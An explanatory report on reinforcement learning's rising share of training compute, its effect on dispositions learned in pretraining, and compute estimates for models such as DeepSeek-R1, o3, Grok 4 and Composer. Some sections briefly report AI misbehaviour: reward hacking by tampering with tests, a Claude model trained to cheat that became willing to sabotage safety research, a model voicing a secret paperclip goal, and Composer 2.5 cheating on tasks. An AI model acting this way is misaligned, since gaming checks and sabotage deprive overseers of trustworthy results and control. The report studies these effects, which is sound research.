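# Reinforcement learning's growing share of training compute and what happens to pretrained dispositions

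## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and pretrained dispositions

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network learns to predict the next token of a very large, mostly human-written corpus. The resulting model is called the base model, and all later training is called post-training. Post-training includes imitation of chosen examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task and each update makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. For years, pretraining used almost all of the computation. Since late 2024, developers have used more and more for RL, in some reported cases about as much as for pretraining.

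Reinforcement learning's (RL's) growing share of training compute matters for AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend, because much of what makes current models understandable comes from human text. A pretrained disposition is any tendency in how a model acts or reasons that it acquired from predicting such text. Several alignment methods assume that these dispositions survive into the finished model, an assumption that may become less reliable as RL takes up more of the training.

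### The stages of one model

GLM-5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University released in February 2026, went through every training stage, and its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes them in order. The main pretraining corpus held 27 trillion tokens from web pages, code, books and papers. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 2 bits if that probability was one quarter and zero if it was 1. This gives the model a dense training signal, with one correction per token, based on what the text's author wrote.

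Arithmetic and psychology both help a model continue text, so it learns some of each. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To continue it well, the model needs the algorithm for long multiplication. To continue a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, the model needs some grasp of what each of them believes and wants.

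Mid-training, a late phase of GLM-5's predictive training, added about 1.5 trillion tokens. The data included longer documents, synthetic records of AI agents at work, and about 10 million software issues paired with their code changes. Even the predictive training therefore did not use purely human text.

A base model is hard to use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on RL post-training, describes it as "knowledge without behavior". Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model further on chosen examples of good responses. GLM-5's examples covered general chat (including role-play), reasoning, and coding and agent work. People selected and filtered part of this material, but models generated much of it. The team sampled many solutions and kept the good ones, and also drew on expert models that had already gone through RL. The team left mistakes in the records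 of agents' work but excluded them from the loss, so that the model could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on scores for its outputs rather than on examples to imitate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines RL from human feedback as training that rewards outputs that align with human preferences and penalises those that do not. Developers usually score outputs with a reward model trained to predict what people would prefer, rather than having a person score each one. The preference judgements used to train the reward model may come from people or from an AI. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an early openly released reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek had an existing model compare each pair of answers four times, then kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner to train its reward model for helpfulness.

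Outcome-reward RL, which many papers call "RL with verifiable rewards" (RLVR), scores attempts by their result, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. GLM-5 went through two stages of it. The reasoning stage mixed mathematics, science, code and problems that call for tools, favoring problems that the previous GLM model rarely or never solved but stronger models could solve. An automatic judge marked each attempt pass or fail. The agent stage then used more than 10,000 environments built from real software engineering, along with command-line tasks and multi-step searches.

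In the reasoning stage, the model generates a group of 32 rollouts (complete attempts) for each problem. Each rollout gets an advantage, equal to its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 8 of the 32 succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training raises the probability of every token in a successful rollout, including steps that didn't help, and lowers the probability of every token in a failed one. If all 32 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The outcome reward therefore selects among attempts that the base model supplies. *What Broke & Why* argues on this basis that RL reshapes the attempts a model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes.

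RL recipes often penalize KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, to keep the model near a reference version of itself. The GLM-5 team removed this penalty from the reasoning stage because RL then improved the model faster, a choice that bears directly on dispositions.

After these two stages, the team ran what it calls general RL, which covers everyday writing, conversation and style. The order varies across the industry, and developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work, according to *What Broke & Why*. GLM-5's training had one more step. Training for one objective after another had tended to weaken skills learned in earlier stages, so the team used checkpoints from those stages as teachers and trained the final model towards their token probabilities. Developers thus already treat loss between stages as a practical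 problem, at least for capabilities.

### Rewarding character and rewarding success

Any count of RL compute combines two uses of RL that affect dispositions differently. In one, developers choose the character traits they want and reward them directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe work of this kind at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They listed fifteen traits, including truthfulness and corrigibility (staying open to correction by people), and had a language model generate difficult conversations in twelve domains, each with its own marking criteria. In one conversation, a user drafting a health article cannot find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. A plain retraction scores well, while a newly invented citation loses marks.

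A reward for task success works differently. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, from a base model without supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded only correct final answers and a required format. It didn't constrain the reasoning before the answer, because it hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model could find. Such a reward doesn't directly target honesty or warmth, so any change in them is a side effect.

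Side effects can be large, though. The best-known cause is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, such as by tampering with the tests a program has to pass. *The persona selection model* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, and Claude also became willing to sabotage safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. These wider effects went away when the instructions explicitly asked for the cheating. Two runs of outcome-reward RL with equal compute could therefore affect a model's character quite differently, depending on how easy the tasks are to cheat on and how the prompts frame them.

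The two uses overlap in practice. GLM-5's general RL stage scored both factual accuracy and empathy, and the team added answers by human experts as examples of style, because training on model-written answers alone had drifted towards verbose and formulaic prose. But the two uses probably do not scale equally well. The second RL stage in *DeepSeek-R1* used preference rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, since longer training against the reward model could lead to reward hacking. For the same reason, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks. An answer key is harder to exploit than a model of human taste, which gives developers a reason to put additional RL compute into task success. Better reward models may change this. The GLM-5 team found that language models that write out an evaluation are harder to exploit than those that only output a score, though their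 verdicts vary more.

### Character, concepts and readable reasoning

At least three things go under the name of pretrained dispositions, and there is no reason to expect RL to treat them alike.

One is character, including values. An Anthropic model running a small vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has produced expressions of panic while playing Pokémon, and its play seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues, who collected these cases, know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward emotional language, and the panic did not help Gemini win. Their explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, which are characters with traits and goals, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant,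 the one users normally interact with. On this account, the model said it was wearing a blazer because a human shopkeeper in its pretraining data might have worn one.

Human concepts and ways of solving problems shape what happens inside the model and may not show in its manner. Researchers can identify patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. One such pattern is strongly active when the model reads text in which people flatter each other. If a researcher artificially strengthens this pattern while the model is answering as the Assistant, the answers become sycophantic. The model therefore uses the concept it formed from human flattery in its own behaviour. The long multiplication in the 347 × 28 example is a problem-solving method that the model likewise inherited from humans.

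Another pretrained disposition is reasoning in readable human language. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people can read it to see how the model reached its answer. Partway through RL, R1-Zero interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back over the problem step by step. Outcome-reward RL had made such reflection more frequent, but the model expressed it in ordinary English.

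Over R1-Zero's training, its average accuracy on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its chain of thought became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language, which improved readability but slightly reduced performance. So a reward for correct answers does not by itself keep reasoning readable, and keeping it readable can lower performance. Mixed English and Chinese is still human language, and the episode is no evidence that the model's concepts or character had changed. A model could also go on writing clear English while relying on concepts that no person has. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their account predicts readable reasoning. It would if the model treats the chain of thought as something the Assistant is thinking, but might not if the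 chain is only a computation on the way to an answer.

### What else human text supplies

A model that keeps what it learned from human text can still be misaligned, because that text also contains cruelty, fraud and many stories about murderous machines. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a safety classifier over a 500-billion-token sample of a public pretraining corpus and classed 5.5% of the tokens as belonging to harmful documents. They describe the usual assistant as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers, with values that come from whatever those fragments happened to contain.

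Some of the bad material concerns AI specifically. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the opening of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with the goal of making paperclips, the stock example in writing about AI catastrophe. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so such writing is the obvious source. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* cites experimental evidence from Tice and colleagues (2026), who added synthetic documents about misaligned AI to a model's training and found that the model became more misaligned. Documents about well-behaved AI appeared to have the opposite effect.

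If RL dilutes pretrained dispositions, losing some of them will do no harm. The worry is that it will dilute the ones alignment methods use. The same OpenAI post notes that earlier work had not tested whether the effects of interventions on the training text persist through the reasoning post-training that frontier models receive. Anthropic raises the concern about its own account of personas, saying that models with longer and more intensive post-training might be less persona-like.

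### Compute share and influence on behaviour

The RL-to-pretraining ratio is the compute spent on a model's RL divided by the compute spent on its pretraining. It does not measure how much RL changes the model's pretrained dispositions, because a training stage's share of compute is different from its influence on behaviour.

Pretraining can teach a model far more per unit of compute than reinforcement learning (RL). *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information each method can deliver. Late in pretraining, each token still carries roughly 3 bits that the model could not have predicted. A pass-or-fail RL task yields at most 1 bit per rollout, and only if the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate, it yields about 0.47 bits. Rollouts of 10,000 tokens therefore provide at most 0.0001 bits per token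 generated. Long agent tasks may need rollouts of a million tokens, which provide at most a millionth of a bit per token. RL then offers roughly a million times less to learn per unit of compute, so if both methods received equal compute, nearly everything the model knows would still come from pretraining.

These are upper bounds on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it did learn, and scoring partial success would raise the bound for RL. Bits also differ in importance. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board takes many bits to record and matters to almost nobody, while the difference between an agent that reports a failed test and one that hides it might take very few to specify. RL could therefore supply a tiny fraction of the information in a model and still determine much of its behavior.

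The experiment at OpenAI gives this some support. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of RL compute. One received the standard mixture of RL data, and the other received the same mixture with 5% replaced by the conversations that reward beneficial traits. The second model did better on 44 of 53 alignment-related evaluations outside its training data, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for multiple tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. In a narrower version, the replacement data came only from health conversations, and 17 evaluations unrelated to health still improved, including tests of reward hacking in code. Many of the evaluations are OpenAI's own, and the starting model had already received earlier training from the company. Even so, both models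 in each comparison had the same RL-to-pretraining ratio, so the ratio can't explain the differences between them.

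## How much compute reinforcement learning takes, from o1 to 2026

Calculating the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute requires both totals, and developers rarely publish either. OpenAI introduced o1, the model that made "reasoning model" a common term, in 2024 without disclosing how much RL went into it. Most figures since then are outside estimates or comparisons between two models from the same company, and their reliability depends on how people count the compute.

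### Counting operations

The standard unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. For each token it processes, a model performs about two of these per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Learning from the token takes about four more per parameter, because the training program has to work backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. For pretraining, this gives:

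pretraining FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula counts only active parameters because many large models route each token through a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

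In RL, the model first has to write the text it will learn from. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so:

RL FLOP ≈ 8 × active parameters × rollout tokens

The factor of 8 is a rule of thumb, and the training recipe can raise or lower it. A KL penalty usually means running the reference model over every rollout, which adds about 2. A second round of training on the same rollouts adds 6. If the team discards some rollouts before training, for instance because every attempt at a problem failed, the factor is 2 for those tokens instead of 8.

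Long rollouts also take more compute than the formula gives, because it leaves out attention, the part of the network that draws information from earlier tokens. Attention takes more compute as the text grows. When DeepSeek-V3 generates text, attention takes about as much compute as everything included in the formula once there are roughly 5,000 earlier tokens. Many other models reach that point only with much longer text.

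### DeepSeek-R1, estimated and disclosed

For DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, there is both an outside estimate and a later account from the developer. The estimate appeared soon after the release in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, by Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the compute behind AI models. The first version of DeepSeek's paper did not say how many rollouts the training used, so Erdil pieced the number together. The paper's charts showed about 8,000 training steps and an average rollout of about 4,000 tokens. For the size of each step, he borrowed the settings of an earlier DeepSeek project, which had used 1,024 questions with 64 attempts at each. Together these give about 2 trillion tokens, and therefore:

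8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

That is a little under 20% of the compute for pretraining the base model. Erdil derived the factor of 8 differently, allowing 4 for generation, because V3's attention takes a lot of compute, and 4 for the backward part of training. He was least certain about the size of each step and thought the result could easily be double the true figure.

Erdil's estimate was further off than that. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1*, and its supplementary material gave R1's training cost for the first time, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The new version also gives the missing settings. R1-Zero, the forerunner trained by RL alone, went through 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That makes 512 rollouts per step, whereas Erdil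 had assumed 65,536.

These settings cap the number of tokens. DeepSeek cut rollouts off at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 tokens after that. If every rollout had run to its limit, the total would have been about 0.21 trillion tokens, a tenth of the estimate. At 8 operations per parameter, that is about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of pretraining compute. Attention would add compute for rollouts that long, but most were probably far shorter. With Erdil's average of 4,000 tokens, the total is about 21 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of pretraining compute. His average covers roughly the first 8,000 steps, and responses became much longer once DeepSeek raised the limit, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

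DeepSeek reported its compute use in GPU-hours, or hours of work by a single training chip. R1-Zero took 101,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, R1 took 41,000, and creating data for supervised fine-tuning took 5,000. The total of 147,000 hours comes to $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It is about 5.5% of the 2,664,000 hours that V3's pretraining took on the same type of chip.

Even this figure depends on whether R1-Zero's training counts as part of R1's. According to Erdil, DeepSeek used R1-Zero to help write a set of examples, then trained R1 from the base model rather than from R1-Zero's weights. If only the hours spent on R1 itself count, the share is about 1.5%.

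The estimate of 20% was therefore too high by a factor of about ten or more. The other percentages are all defensible and differ because they measure different things. Erdil's estimate of 7 to 8 days for the R1-Zero run was close to the 198 hours (about 8 days) that DeepSeek later reported, but the length of a run doesn't show how many rollouts ran in parallel.

### Operations, chip time and dollars

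By the upper bound above, R1-Zero needed at most about 2% as many operations as V3's pretraining, but it took 3.8% as much chip time, mainly because generating text uses chips inefficiently. In pretraining, the whole text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. In generation, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every new token, and much of its arithmetic capacity sits idle while it does. Developers reduce this idle time by generating many rollouts together, but the benefit is limited because some rollouts finish long before others.

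Engineers measure the loss as utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that goes into useful operations. Erdil put V3's pretraining at about 23%. Dividing R1-Zero's operations by its chip time gives roughly 1% to 11%, depending on how long the rollouts were. Erdil had argued that RL could take as much chip time as pretraining only if its utilization fell to around 5%, which he considered unrealistic, but it may well have been that low. His token count was at least ten times too high, but his estimate of $1 million for R1's training was only about three and a half times too high because his errors partly cancelled.

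To convert operations into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

For pretraining they assume a utilization of 15% to 35%. For RL, the main text of their article gives 5% to 20% and the appendix 1% to 10%, suggesting how little anyone outside the companies knows about RL utilization. At mid-range values, an operation in RL takes about two to seven times as much chip time as one in pretraining. So if a company spent the same number of GPU-hours on both stages, RL would involve between a seventh and a little under half as many operations as pretraining. A claim that RL has caught up with pretraining is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to GPU-hours or operations.

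RL's cost in dollars is not always proportional to its FLOP or GPU-hours. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the set-up for a coding model from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. During RL, a partner company generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe, while Cursor trained the model on separate machines. Each rollout also needed a virtual computer with a codebase to work on, and Cursor's system can run hundreds of thousands of these per cluster. These virtual computers add to the dollar cost, but they run largely on CPUs, so they add nothing to the model's FLOP and little or nothing to its GPU-hours.

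A plain count of FLOP also adds together operations of different precision as if they were the same, although chips handle less precise numbers faster. In much of Composer 2's RL, for example, the forward calculations used 4-bit numbers and the backward ones 8-bit numbers.

### What the count can miss

Some training belongs to neither side of the ratio. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Before any RL, Cursor continued the pretraining on a large collection of mostly code. The model was still learning to predict text, with the same loss as in ordinary pretraining, but this stage came after Moonshot had finished its own work and focused on one subject. Counting it as post-training makes the later stages look larger. The distinction matters for pretrained dispositions because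 more practice at predicting code may narrow a model's habits, but it does not reward the model for getting a result.

Synthetic data creates a different problem, because a model trained on another model's output could pick up habits that RL produced in that other model, without any increase in its own RL compute. In a 2025 review of the public evidence, Epoch AI gives two examples of reasoning models with very small RL stages, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Before its own RL, each learned to imitate reasoning written by other models, including DeepSeek-R1 for Llama-Nemotron and OpenAI's o3-mini for Phi-4-reasoning.

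All of DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 of its 2,788,000 GPU-hours, or about 0.2%. But that post-training included copying reasoning ability from models in the R1 series, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* doesn't list the cost of those models in its table of expenses.

Post-training also uses compute on runs that are later discarded. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and code are public. The institute ran each stage of post-training several times to find good settings. For supervised fine-tuning alone, it tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Those runs took about 37,000 GPU-hours in total, and the finished version needed perhaps a quarter of that. The paper explains that post-training, and RL in particular, requires more experiments because its theory is less developed than that of pretraining. Pretraining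 still took most of Olmo 3's GPU-hours.

Denain and Wu estimate that the final training of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Their estimates for two Chinese companies, Z.ai (Zhipu AI, the maker of GLM-5) and MiniMax, are 12.3% and 22.6%, over periods that run into 2025. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These estimates do not separate RL from pretraining. If RL needs more trial and error, as the Olmo team suggests, its share of a company's compute spending could be larger than its share of any released model's training compute would indicate. But an abandoned experiment affects a particular model's dispositions only through what the developers learned from it.

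### What developers have reported

Companies usually compare a new model's compute with its predecessor's, which leaves the starting level unknown. In April 2025 OpenAI showed a chart of training compute for o1 and o3 in a livestream, and it repeated the main point in its announcement of o3 (OpenAI, 2025). xAI made several claims about the RL behind Grok 4 in July 2025. The Information reported one version, and *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (Buntz, 2025) reported another. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* paraphrased xAI's own post. The highest figures come from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) and its product page *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

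| Date | Model and speaker | Claim | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3: OpenAI, in a livestream chart and its announcement | The chart puts o3 at 10 times o1's training compute. OpenAI writes of "an additional order of magnitude" | Whether the chart counts only RL, and how much o1 used |
| 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra: Nvidia's GPU-hours, converted by Epoch AI | RL took 140,000 H100-hours, under 1% of the original base model's pretraining | Utilization, which Epoch AI assumed to be 30% |
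| 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning: Microsoft's settings, converted by Epoch AI | RL used about 460 million tokens, under 0.01% of pretraining compute | The average rollout length, which Epoch AI read off a chart |
| July 2025 | Grok 4: xAI, at its launch and in a post | 10 times Grok 3's RL compute (The Information); 10 times any rival's (Buntz); RL "at pretraining scale" (Quantum Zeitgeist); a launch slide suggesting as much RL as pretraining | The unit, and which comparison xAI meant |
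| September 2025 | DeepSeek-R1: DeepSeek, in its *Nature* paper | 147,000 H800-hours, equal to 5.5% of the base's pretraining hours | Whether R1-Zero's training belongs in the total |
| February 2026 | Composer 1.5: Cursor | RL scaled 20 times on the same pretrained model; post-training compute exceeded the base's pretraining | The base model, the unit, and how much of the post-training was RL |
| May 2026 (release of the model) | Composer 2.5: Cursor | 85% of compute in "additional training and RL" | The unit, and how much was continued pretraining |

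The ratio depends as much on the compute used to pretrain the base model as on the amount of RL. A developer who starts from a base model that took little compute can reach a high ratio with a modest amount of RL. Llama-Nemotron Ultra's RL took about as many GPU-hours as all of R1's additional training, though on a slightly different chip. Its ratio is still far lower because its original base, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, took about twelve times as much compute to pretrain as R1's base, DeepSeek-V3.

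#### From o1 to o3

The label on OpenAI's chart was ambiguous, but Epoch AI concluded that the chart almost certainly showed RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but already scored about 25% on a difficult mathematics competition. A model with so little training, including pretraining, could hardly have done that. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches o3 and o4-mini AI models that think with images* reports that OpenAI's researchers cited more than 10 times the training compute of previous versions at a press conference. That agrees with the chart but doesn't establish how much compute o1 used.

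Epoch AI suggested R1 as a possible baseline because it performed about as well as o1, but noted that the two models probably differed in size and efficiency. The result depends heavily on the estimate of R1's RL compute. If R1's RL took 20% of V3's pretraining compute, ten times as much RL would take twice that pretraining compute, but if it took 2% or less, the result would be a fifth at most. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for o3.

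The correction also weakens an argument in the same review. Epoch AI reasoned that o1 and o3 were probably not many orders of magnitude behind the largest training runs of the time, which exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, because two other models, R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra, had already used more than 10²³ FLOP for RL. But with DeepSeek's settings, R1-Zero would have used about 6 × 10²² FLOP even if every rollout had reached its limit. The figure for Llama-Nemotron Ultra is based on 30% utilization during RL and would be about 5 × 10²² FLOP at 10%.

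A January 2025 remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has held up better. He wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that increasing that spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 is within that range.

#### Grok 4

Grok 4 was the first large general-purpose model for which a developer appeared to claim as much RL as pretraining. The versions of the claim are not quite consistent. In one, Grok 4 had ten times as much RL as Grok 3. In another, it had ten times as much as any rival model, which xAI could hardly have known. Musk also said that training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4. But if Grok 4 received the same pretraining as Grok 3, plus an equal amount of RL, its total would be no more than double Grok 3's. The second tenfold increase therefore probably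 refers to RL alone. If so, Grok 3's RL was about a tenth of its pretraining.

The phrase "pretraining scale" is also ambiguous. It could mean that RL and pretraining used equal compute, or only that RL ran on a cluster as large as one used for pretraining. Quantum Zeitgeist connects the phrase with xAI's cluster of 200,000 GPUs, and adds that better infrastructure and algorithms had made training six times more efficient. It isn't clear whether xAI's tenfold increase includes that gain.

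Even if the slide did show equal amounts, a company would most naturally report chip time rather than operations. xAI charged $15 for a million tokens of Grok 4's output and $3 for a million tokens of input, which suggests that generating a token takes around five times as much chip time as reading one. Equal chip time could therefore mean that RL used only a fifth as many operations as pretraining. This estimate is rough, because prices reflect more than cost and RL also includes training passes that run more efficiently than generation.

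#### The Composer models

Cursor says more directly that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining its base model. If almost all of that post-training was RL, the twentyfold increase implies that RL for Composer 1 had already used at least about 5% as much compute as pretraining its base. Cursor released the two models a few months apart, so the ratio rose very quickly. But the company doesn't name the base model, and outsiders can't check how much compute its pretraining took.

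Cursor does name the base model for Composer 2.5. According to its research post of the same title, the model started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2. If 85% of the compute came after that checkpoint and all of it was RL, the RL-to-pretraining ratio would be about 5.7, by far the highest in the table. But the 85% includes continued pretraining. If RL and continued pretraining each used half of it, RL would be 2.8 times Moonshot's original training, but only about three quarters of all the predictive training, Moonshot's and Cursor's combined. RL would exceed that total only if it made up at least 59% of Cursor's share. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how Cursor carried out both stages for the previous model, but its main text does not give the compute for either. Cursor also doesn't say whether the remaining 15% covers only Moonshot's pretraining or its post-training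 as well.

Cursor used part of the RL compute in these totals to shape its models' style and habits directly, as well as to reward working code. For Composer 2, it added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. For Composer 2.5, it also used written hints to train the model towards better behavior at particular points in a rollout. Most of the tasks were still software engineering, and Composer 2.5 found ways to cheat on some of them.

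As of October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published an RL-to-pretraining compute ratio for any of their leading models. The public evidence that RL has caught up with pretraining comes from an ambiguous xAI slide and from Cursor, whose models specialize in code. Cursor reports that coding performance kept rising as it scaled RL, which shows that a developer can use as much compute on RL as on pretraining and still see improvement. This evidence does not establish the ratio for the assistants that most people use.

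## Whether the share will keep rising

RL compute apparently grew tenfold between o1 and o3, which OpenAI released four months apart. In Epoch AI's May 2025 review of reasoning models, Josh You argued that growth at this rate could not last. RL compute could grow so fast only because it started far below the compute of the largest training runs. Once it caught up, it could grow only as fast as they did, about fourfold a year.

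### When RL catches up with total compute

If RL compute grows tenfold every four months and total training compute grows fourfold a year, then over t months the gap between them shrinks by a factor of:

10^(t/4) ÷ 4^(t/12) ≈ 10^(t/5)

A hundredfold gap therefore takes about ten months to close, and a thousandfold gap about fifteen. Epoch AI forecast that RL compute would probably catch up with the largest training runs by 2026. It assumed that the best reasoning models had used about as much RL compute as DeepSeek-R1, then estimated at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and that this amount would keep growing tenfold every three to five months. The largest runs exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, so at the four-month pace the gap would close in about eleven months. DeepSeek's later figures put R1-Zero at 6 × 10²² FLOP or less, which adds at least five months and delays the crossover from spring to autumn 2026. But R1 may have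 been a poor guide to the leading models, since o3 could have used far more RL.

The forecast has only partly held up. xAI's slide suggested equal amounts of RL and pretraining compute as early as July 2025, and Cursor claimed in February 2026 to have used more compute for post-training than for pretraining. Google seems to have devoted a much smaller share to post-training. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimated that Google's post-training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro was less than 5% of its pretraining compute, and that it used more for Gemini 3 but still little compared with its rivals. They estimated around 5% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Kourabi and Patel, who are industry analysts, don't explain how they arrived at these figures.

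The convergence argument implies a limit on how fast RL compute can grow, but not on the RL-to-pretraining ratio. A company that goes from an equal split to using nine tenths of its training compute for RL increases its RL compute by a factor of only 1.8, but raises the ratio from 1 to 9. Whether a company would want to do that depends on how much the extra RL improves its models.

### What ten times more RL buys

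In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate the returns. The chart for o1 has two panels. One plots accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, against the compute used for RL, and the other plots it against the compute used for inference, which means running the finished model to produce an answer. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Ord could tell that both were logarithmic and covered a factor of about 100.

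Over that range, extra inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while extra RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The line for RL is roughly half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute as in inference compute. A company would need about 10,000 times more RL to match the gain from 100 times more inference.

OpenAI's chart for o3 has a similar slope, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same scores, as his rule predicts for a tenfold difference in RL. o3 in turn needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5, which he took as a sign that GPT-5 had received ten times as much RL as o3. This comparison can't test the rule, because OpenAI hasn't said how much RL went into GPT-5.

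Such returns were a bargain while RL was cheap. If r is the RL-to-pretraining ratio, then a tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by:

(1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r)

If RL compute grows tenfold and pretraining compute stays fixed, total training compute rises by only 9% when the starting ratio of RL to pretraining is 0.01. It rises 5.5 times when the ratio is 1, and about 9 times when it is 10. Ord estimated in October 2025 that companies had increased RL compute a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million, which is impossible for the foreseeable future. He thought the leading companies could afford perhaps one more tenfold increase before cheap scaling ended.

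Ord's comparison with pretraining is less secure. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. According to two earlier estimates, the same gain would take 1,000 times more inference, which by Ord's rule means a million times more RL. The last figure combines a slope from one company's charts for one competition with estimates from quite different systems, and any error in either grows rapidly when extrapolated over a millionfold increase.

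One of several objections in replies to the essay was that extra inference eventually stops helping, and that RL raises the level at which this happens. A model with little RL might never match GPT-5, however long it ran, so an exchange rate between RL and inference would undervalue RL if it were measured where extra inference still helps a lot. Ord agreed that RL had made longer reasoning useful, with chains of thought about 30 times longer in the first reasoning models. But he pointed out that longer chains add to the cost of every answer.

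Ord had linked the shallow slope to how little a model learns from each rollout. In another reply, a critic pointed out that a constant handicap would shift the line sideways without changing its slope. Ord agreed, and they discussed another possible cause, rollouts that get longer during training. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. Developers could counter this by limiting rollout length or improving the tasks. The critic guessed that RL would then need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain, rather than Ord's figure of 3 times.

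Another objection was that models can't learn some skills from existing text. If so, companies might spend most of their compute on RL even if pretraining gave better returns on every skill models could learn either way.

### Fitted curves and ceilings

OpenAI's charts cover a few models whose training may have differed in many ways. For a controlled test, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on about 53,000 mathematics problems, less 1,000 that they set aside. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of those 1,000 problems, and the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to its pass rate:

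R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the RL compute so far, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

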